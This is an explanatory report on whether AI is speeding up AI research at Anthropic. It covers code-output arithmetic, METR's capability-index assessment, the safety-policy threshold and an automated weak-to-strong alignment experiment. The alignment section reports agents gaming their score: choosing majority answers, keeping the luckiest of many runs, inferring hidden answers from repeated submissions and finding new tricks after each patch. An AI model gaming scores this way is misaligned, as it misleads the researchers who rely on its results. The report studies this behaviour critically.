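| Activity | Experiments per person | Splitting one study into many small runs |
| Activity | Lines of code | Longer code for the same function |
| Activity | Share of code that AI writes | More code of little value |
| Successful result | Share of tasks completed | Easier tasks, or less careful checking |
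| Successful result | Number of tasks completed | More tasks that weren't holding up any project |

In its November report, OpenAI lists experiments, lines of code and a capability index under "outputs". Only the index measures the models that the research produces. The number of experiments is closer to a measure of activity, because a failed experiment counts as much as one that improves the next model.

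Completed tasks are better evidence than hours of agent work or lines of code. But a project may be held up by something other than those tasks, in which case successfully completing many of them won't finish it sooner.

### Bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a project takes 40 hours, half of them coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours and everything else still takes 20. The project now takes 22.5 hours, so it goes 40/22.5, or about 1.8, times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If coding makes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster:

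project speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that is coding | Project speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Project speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

When coding is half the work, even instant coding can only double a project's speed. The gain is smaller if agents create work elsewhere. In the 40-hour project, five extra hours of checking AI-written code would cut the speed-up from 1.8 to about 1.5. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

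The arithmetic assumes that each project needs as much code as before, so engineers who finish 1.8 times as many projects would write only 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers write eight times as much, so they must be producing far more code for each hour of other work. The value of that extra code determines how much faster their research goes.

### What eight times as much code implies

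Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work this out with a standard tool from economics, a production function, which gives the value of what someone produces from the amounts of each ingredient. His simplest version has two ingredients, code (*C*) and everything else a researcher does (*N*). If researchers used to spend half their time coding:

value of research = *C*<sup>0.5</sup> × *N*<sup>0.5</sup>

With eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, the value rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83. This is more than the 1.8 from the bottleneck calculation because code can replace some of the other work. For example, two researchers who disagree about which design is better can build both instead of arguing. But each additional line is worth less than the one before, so the gain is much smaller than eightfold.

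How easily code can replace other work is uncertain. Economists describe it with a number, *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. At *σ* = 0 the ingredients are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and the result is Amdahl's law. The formula above corresponds to *σ* = 1. For other values, write *s* for how many times faster coding goes per hour, *U* for the researcher speed-up (how many times faster researchers would have to do everything to achieve the same) and *M* for the growth in code. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

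*U* = (0.5 + 0.5*s*<sup>*σ* − 1</sup>)<sup>1/(*σ* − 1)</sup>
*M* = *s*<sup>*σ*</sup> × *U*<sup>1 − *σ*</sup>

Setting *M* to 8 gives these results:

| *σ* | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times faster | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times faster | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times faster | 83% | 2.91 |

The researcher speed-up hardly changes across these values of *σ*. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers shift time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. Kwa prefers data on code output to data on coding speed, because knowing only that coding was eight times faster would leave the researcher speed-up anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5 across the same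 values.

At *σ* = 0, code output could at most double, so eightfold growth seems to rule out the strictest kind of bottleneck only if the new lines are worth as much as the old ones, which there are good reasons to doubt. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code of the old kind, which the simple formula converts to a researcher speed-up of 2.1.

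Some of the code may also be nearly useless. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI-written code were 1.5 times as long and about half of it had very little value, the real increase would be closer to 2.5 times. The researcher speed-up would then be about 1.6, close to Redwood's rough guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview.

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and it more than tripled in the next six months. He still thinks a speed-up above 2 is likely. His estimate depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly, but they may now write more code just because it has become more fun. The eightfold figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so a few people who merge very large amounts could raise it even if the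 typical engineer's output stayed the same.

### When compute is the limit

If experiments already wait in a queue for chips, researchers who prepare them twice as fast only make the queue longer. Progress can then speed up only if researchers choose better experiments or find ways to run them with less compute.

A less extreme assumption is that labour and compute can partly replace each other. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

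speed-up of AI progress = (researcher speed-up)<sup>0.55</sup> × (growth in compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

With compute unchanged, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 times makes AI progress 1.77 times faster, and doubling AI progress requires a speed-up of about 3.5 times. Other estimates give compute more weight. Redwood Research guesses that doubling AI progress requires a researcher speed-up of about 5 times, derives 40 times from Anthropic's estimate, and notes that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times. The table applies a formula of the same form, fitted to each of these figures, to Kwa's result and to the lower one based on Rush's guesses.

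| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double AI progress | Speed-up of AI progress if researchers are 2.83 times faster | Speed-up of AI progress if researchers are 1.6 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Redwood's guess | 5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's estimate, as Redwood reads it | 40 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The same eightfold growth in code is therefore compatible with AI progress that is 10% or 80% faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the higher figure, because if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 80% faster. But that assessment is very uncertain and describes October, several months after the code count.

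## The rise of Anthropic's capability index

METR's public case that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace relies mainly on a capability index, which measures AI progress more directly than counts of code or agent hours do. The index can help show whether progress sped up, but not whether AI was the cause.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks saturate, so no single one can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, puts tests of different difficulty on a single scale by using models that have taken several of them. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the gap shows how much harder the second is. Researchers can then compare a model that has taken only the hard test with a model that has taken only the easy one.

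The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A computer searches for the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method works even when most models have not been run on most of the benchmarks.

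The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154. The table shows how the formula works for three invented models and two invented benchmarks, with *a* set to 0.1.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 50% | 5% |
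| B | 135 | 82% | 18% |
| C | 150 | 95% | 50% |

Each model is 15 index points above the one before. From A to B, the score rises by 32 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 13 on the hard one. From B to C, it rises by 13 on the easy benchmark and 32 on the hard one.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines its own results with Epoch AI's public data, but few results link the two sets, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. Other companies can't easily train on Anthropic's private tests, but outsiders can't rerun them, and Anthropic's own researchers may be working to improve scores on them.

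### Where the line bends

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before it

A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. When Anthropic released its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported the ratio for more than one breakpoint.

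| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slope before the break is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all the difference comes from the slope after it. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Over two months, a one-point error in a model's score changes the yearly rate by 6 points, and errors of several points are common. For example, the 95% interval for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public index runs from about 130 to 139.

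Analysts who choose a breakpoint after seeing the scores may also favour the one that gives the most striking result. Epoch AI avoids this in its own work by using a statistical criterion to choose the breakpoint, and it adds a break only if the better fit justifies the more complicated line. It also compares broken lines with smooth curves, since progress may speed up gradually.

The jump from a single strong model can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a company trains an unusually large model that adds a one-time jump of 6 points. The index gains 21 points that year, or 1.4 times the usual amount, but only 15 the next year. If the pace had doubled, it would gain 30 points in both years.

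At first Mythos Preview looked like a jump of this kind. Anthropic put it 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above that trend.

Later models, including some that Anthropic has not released, changed the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times once METR included them.

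A jump and a smaller acceleration could also have happened together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the scores quite well. The slope rises to 1.69 times the old one if ten weeks are allowed for Mythos Preview to start affecting research. dprkay still thinks METR is probably right about a current rate of about 2, but suspects that it was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

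### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, data on AI use and the staff surveys that Lorica mentions. It dated unreleased models by when most employees could first use them, which put them on the same timeline as public ones. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

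Anthropic could decline requests for information. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
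|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence outside the index, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

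METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise that followed, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poorer guide to progress. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so it may have made some of its later gains by catching up.

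Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists some of what the public can't see, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

A basic objection to all these ratios is that the index may not have equal intervals. Suppose models A, B and C in the earlier table came out a year apart. The rate of progress is then steady on the index, falls by more than half on the easy benchmark, and more than doubles on the hard one. It is steady on the index only because the formula assumes a particular S-shaped curve. A statistician could stretch the top of the scale, change the curve to match, and still predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. The scores therefore show the order of the three models, but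 not whether the gap in capability between A and B is the same size as the gap between B and C.

METR's result means that capability rose as much in one year as it previously did in two. This assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR tested how much such assumptions matter by varying what it assumed about the spread of task difficulty. The result ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the scores about equally well.

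Estimates of an earlier acceleration also depended on the measure. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while time horizons began growing only 40% faster in October 2024. As dprkay points out, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. Progress measured in hours of human work would therefore have been accelerating all along.

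The straightness of the earlier trend isn't conclusive, because it could partly reflect how people make tests. dprkay suspects that the index may tend to produce straight lines, since people write new benchmarks in response to better models and developers train their models with benchmarks in mind.

Two good replies weaken the objection, though they don't fully answer it. METR's estimate stayed above 1 under every assumption in its range, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. A stretched scale should also make every company's line bend at the same score, but OpenAI's line on the public index bent in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, when the leading scores were much higher. The public scores are noisy, so this comparison is only suggestive.

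The best reply is to measure progress in a unit that doesn't depend on the tests. Researchers can estimate how much more compute they would need to match a new model using last year's methods. If a year's improvements used to be equivalent to multiplying compute by 3 and are now equivalent to multiplying it by 9, the pace has doubled in the sense that two years at the old pace would have given the same gain (3 × 3). An index measures pace well if equal steps on it correspond to equal multiplications of compute. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on this, but Anthropic redacted them.

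### Compute, hiring and AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one obvious alternative to AI as the explanation. dprkay wonders, though, whether compute could still explain a one-time jump at Mythos, even if it doesn't explain the steeper slope.

Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. METR's report quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and dprkay counts two who mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favors a cause other than AI that Anthropic redacted. But one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, as far as compute allows.

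METR concluded that causes other than AI probably contributed heavily to the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It described the 80% as a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. AI's contribution also depends on the overall speedup. An 80% share would mean AI made progress 24% faster if the overall speedup was 1.3x, 80% faster if it was 2x and 160% faster if it was 3x.

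At the time of the assessment, AI mainly helped people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

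This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is over why the faster pace has lasted. If reasoning training is the reason, Anthropic's scores should follow a new straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If help from AI is the reason, and that help grows faster than good ideas become harder to find, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of noisy scores is too little to tell these patterns apart.

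Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI contributed little research labour to the acceleration, a given amount of research effort must now produce more progress than people thought, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster. He thinks either result makes it somewhat more likely that AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation. But if the gain came from a single new training method, it may be a poor guide to how productive research will be once that method is no longer new.

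### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. One reason is how much faster she thinks researchers must be working for AI progress to have doubled. She reaches a rough figure in three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
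2. If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute doesn't change, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour. Researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace steady. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra thinks the figure may be about 10.

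Staff estimates seem to match Cotra's figure, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. In informal Slack polls in October, where employees voted with emoji, the average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under the formulas in the previous section, researchers who worked 12 times as fast would make AI progress 1.6 to 3.9 times faster.

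Mowshowitz was less surprised by the doubling than Cotra was, because he thought it matched what the companies had been saying and what people could see of their models. Other well-informed observers had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human researchers, less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or progress could run into bottlenecks.

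METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the result counts against the extreme view that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. He concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation, is more likely than he had thought but far from certain.

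### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic has to decide whether it has reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The August report addressed this possibility, and its public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

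According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". These estimates are all too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to show which side of the threshold the company was on.

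In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it before its models are dangerous.

In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment a few days later and concluded that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

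The policy allows decisions based on expectations, which makes sense for an early warning. Like provisional approval in medicine, this lets people act before the outcome is clear, and waiting for a clear answer from the index could take many more months. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because outsiders can't see the forecasts behind it. Anthropic's statement also leaves unclear whether its July models had already crossed the threshold.

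Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Mowshowitz supports a subpoena to get the full report to Congress.

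## Weak-to-strong supervision scores in automated alignment research

Measures of AI capability don't show whether AI can also speed up alignment research. Few alignment problems come with a score that agents can try to raise, but weak-to-strong supervision does. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of agents had nearly reached the top score in five days. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, the method made no measurable difference.

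### A small model in place of a person

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. This works as long as people can tell. If a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, the people grading it will make mistakes, and training will reward the model for whatever they approve of.

It is hard to study how people could supervise work they can't judge, because such work usually has no answer key. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the person with a small model. This weak "teacher" labels examples, many of them incorrectly, and a stronger "student" then trains on the labels. The researchers hoped that the student already knew enough to learn the intended task without copying the teacher's mistakes.

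They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 points.

| Student's accuracy | Share of the gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 / 20 | 0 |
| 64.6% | 4.6 / 20 | 0.23 |
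| 79.4% | 19.4 / 20 | 0.97 |

In this example, a student with a PGR of 0.97 still gets about one in five answers wrong because the ceiling is 80% accuracy, so PGR shouldn't be read as the percentage of answers that are right.

PGR is also unstable when the gap is small, because, like Freedman's proportion explained, it is a ratio whose denominator can be close to zero. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) warns that PGR can then become arbitrarily large. With a ceiling of 62% instead of 80%, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5 instead of 0.05.

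Burns and colleagues found that students almost always outperformed their teachers. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to real alignment work.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the team as nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code.

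In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion, as the student. Both models are tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours.

The researchers built three tests, each with two possible answers:

- In the chat test, the model had to pick the better of two responses.
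- In the mathematics test, it had to decide whether a solution was correct.
- In the coding test, it had to decide whether a program was correct.

Each test's held-out questions included some that were similar to the training questions and some that were different. In coding, for example, the different questions were harder, and in chat they came from other datasets. The agents worked mainly on chat. They never saw the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back.

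Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would also put in only 112 hours. Part of the gain came from a human decision to give the agents separate starting points. In a run without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times as high as the researchers. Even so, $18,000 is a low price for such a large improvement on the earlier methods.

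### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the labels before the student learns from them. On the chat test it works like this:

1. Before any training, a program asks the strong model which of two responses is better. It uses several wordings, shows the responses in both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers one.
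2. For each pair, the program notes how confident the teacher is, which response the strong model prefers on average, how much that preference varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses these patterns to estimate how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of pairs. This step needs no correct labels.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference to get a probability that each response is the better one.
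5. The student trains on these probabilities. The program then uses the student's predictions to improve its estimate of the teacher's errors, recalculates the probabilities, and goes through the cycle once more.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers response B. Write *p* for the probability that the strong model gives to A being better, and *q* for the chance that the teacher is right on pairs like this:

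P(A is better) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the result is 0.73, so the method replaces the teacher's label. If the strong model only slightly favors A, with *p* at 0.52, the result is 0.42 and the method keeps the teacher's label. The method can therefore correct a teacher only where the strong model clearly favors a different answer.

### From chat to a production model

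The score of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were choosing their methods by how well they did on the same held-out questions that produced the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and tried two of the best methods on mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings for each subject but not changing the methods.

| Test | What was new | Result |
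|---|---|---|
| Chat | Nothing, since the agents developed their methods here | PGR of 0.97 for the best method |
| Mathematics | The subject | 0.94 for the best method, 0.75 for the second |
| Coding | The subject | 0.47 for the best method; the second made performance worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The model, the data and the training system | 0.5 points better with one top method, within the noise |

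The best method did half as well on coding as on mathematics, but still about twice as well as the researchers had done with earlier methods. The second method relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

The last row is the only test on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues applied a method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat responses people find helpful. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical account, it was EM Posterior. If the technical account is right, Anthropic has not reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

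Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step. Sonnet 4's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example where *p* is 0.52. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they made it choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The model, the data and the training system all changed together, so any of them could have contributed.

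An earlier, human-designed method did carry over to the same model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label examples itself and searched for the set of labels that fitted together best. The method worked on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team then used it to train an assistant based on Sonnet 4, which did as well on average as one trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The judge was another Anthropic model, so this success also depends on a proxy. Still, the result suggests that the agents' failure wasn't inevitable.

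### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to get a high PGR without learning anything about weak-to-strong supervision. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which is sensible for code but doesn't help with work that nobody can check.

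Agents also exploited the scoring. They trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the highest-scoring run and built on it. Suppose 100 versions of a model are equally good, but their measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. The best of them will score about 2.5 points above the average. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, that adds about 0.13 to the PGR. Agents also inferred some of the hidden answers from changes in the score between submissions.

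Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using these tricks, and says the tricks don't invalidate its results. The best method's score of 0.94 on mathematics supports this claim for that method, because a method that only exploited the chat questions should not have done so well on another subject.

But the tricks were hard to prevent. None of the researchers had predicted them, and when the researchers patched the tests, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Harder held-out questions from the same subject didn't expose every trick, because some shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on them too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets, and Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the scores.

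Inspection may get less reliable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training agents to win human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They also warn that agents may one day design the measures themselves, so that a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relies on it. For now, Wen and colleagues say they can understand the agents' methods and check them in far less time than it would take to invent them.

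### Whether small models predict large ones

A high PGR on small models is useful to a company only if the same methods work on the models it sells. The 2023 results give reason to doubt that they will, because PGR fell on chess puzzles as the student got larger, though it rose on language tasks.

The best method could also change with model size. Burns and colleagues tried rewarding students for being confident in their own predictions, even when those predictions disagreed with the teacher's. On language tasks, this slightly hurt small students, so a team that tested only small students would have rejected one of the paper's best methods. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

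The size gap between teacher and student also matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that its method helped more when the teacher was close in size to the student, and also when the student was larger. Moving to a larger student with the same teacher therefore has opposing effects, because the larger student increases the benefit while the wider gap reduces it.

Two students of the same size may also respond differently. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues from a simplified mathematical model that a student can outperform its teacher only if it has learned enough from pre-training, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. The supporting experiments mostly test judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the result may not hold for code or mathematics.

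The agents' search could also miss methods that only work on more capable models. Methods that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the student through examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the models were too weak. Wen and colleagues think such methods might work on stronger models. Having the agents test methods on large models from the start would avoid this problem, but the experiment was cheap largely because the models were small.

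A regression like the one for drug trials would have one point per method instead of one per trial, plotting each method's PGR on small models against its gain in production. Anthropic's experiment provides a single point, and the gain is indistinguishable from zero. Wen and colleagues describe four other methods with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, and testing those in production would show whether the higher-scoring ones do better. Even then, PGR could be like cholesterol, which predicts outcomes well for one kind of intervention and poorly for another.

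### Supervising AI beyond human ability

Anthropic chose this problem partly because it hopes to use the resulting methods to train agents to do alignment research that is hard to score. That would require the methods to work when the weak teachers are people, which is a separate question from whether they work on larger models.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to repeat human mistakes. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in imitating small models, and larger students copied their teachers' errors less. Second, the students' pre-training data included plenty of human-level work, so good answers were easy to elicit. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit.

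The agents also received 800 hours of feedback from a server that had the correct answers. Even one decision based on the correct answers can help a lot. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when the student's true accuracy peaked, instead of training to the end, raised PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points. If nobody knows the answers, nobody can train the ceiling model or calculate a PGR, so people would have to develop a method on problems with known answers and then trust it on problems where the answers are unknown.

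Those practice problems may be too clean. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that get accurate answers from a model with no labels, or with labels only for easier tasks. They made the data more realistic in three ways:

- They added a distraction, for example by stating in the prompt that some character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random.
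- They made one kind of example rare, as malicious code is among ordinary code.
- They mixed in political opinions, which have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about them.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods that did poorly, is also the first step of an agent-designed method that scored 0.93. Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers in their coding data to block shortcuts. The balancing made the score harder to game but also made the data less like a real search for rare malicious code.

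An average score also doesn't show which mistakes remain. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs contain a kind of sabotage that the teacher never notices. A student that misses these 10 but judges the rest correctly is 99% accurate, yet it never catches that kind of sabotage. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies cases like this, where the strong model is confidently wrong in the teacher's blind spots, and suggests that variance in the strong model's predictions could give early warning.

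Bowkis and colleagues point out that without some way to judge work on the real task, nobody can confirm that success on a practice task carries over to it. They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict when success will carry over, or find better ways for people to judge difficult work.

Researchers can still test part of the analogy now by using people as the weak teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds supervise a strong model, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. In both cases someone knows the right answers, so researchers can calculate a PGR.

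The 2025 study by Wen and colleagues included a small test of this kind. The task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, with the bloggers' stated genders providing the correct labels. Five people reached 60% accuracy. A model trained on its own labels reached 80%, as good as one trained on the correct labels and better than one trained on the people's labels. But the same method did no better than chance at predicting the researchers' undisclosed preference for poems that mentioned the sun. The method can draw out a concept that is already salient in the model, but it can't discover an unusual preference that nobody has specified.

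A model that judges answers accurately may still be a poor guide for training another model, which could learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors. Burns and colleagues did not test this kind of training. PGR on these tasks measures how well a model judges answers, not how it behaves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later had agents work directly on ten kinds of misbehaviour.

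## Alignment test scores and behaviour in real use

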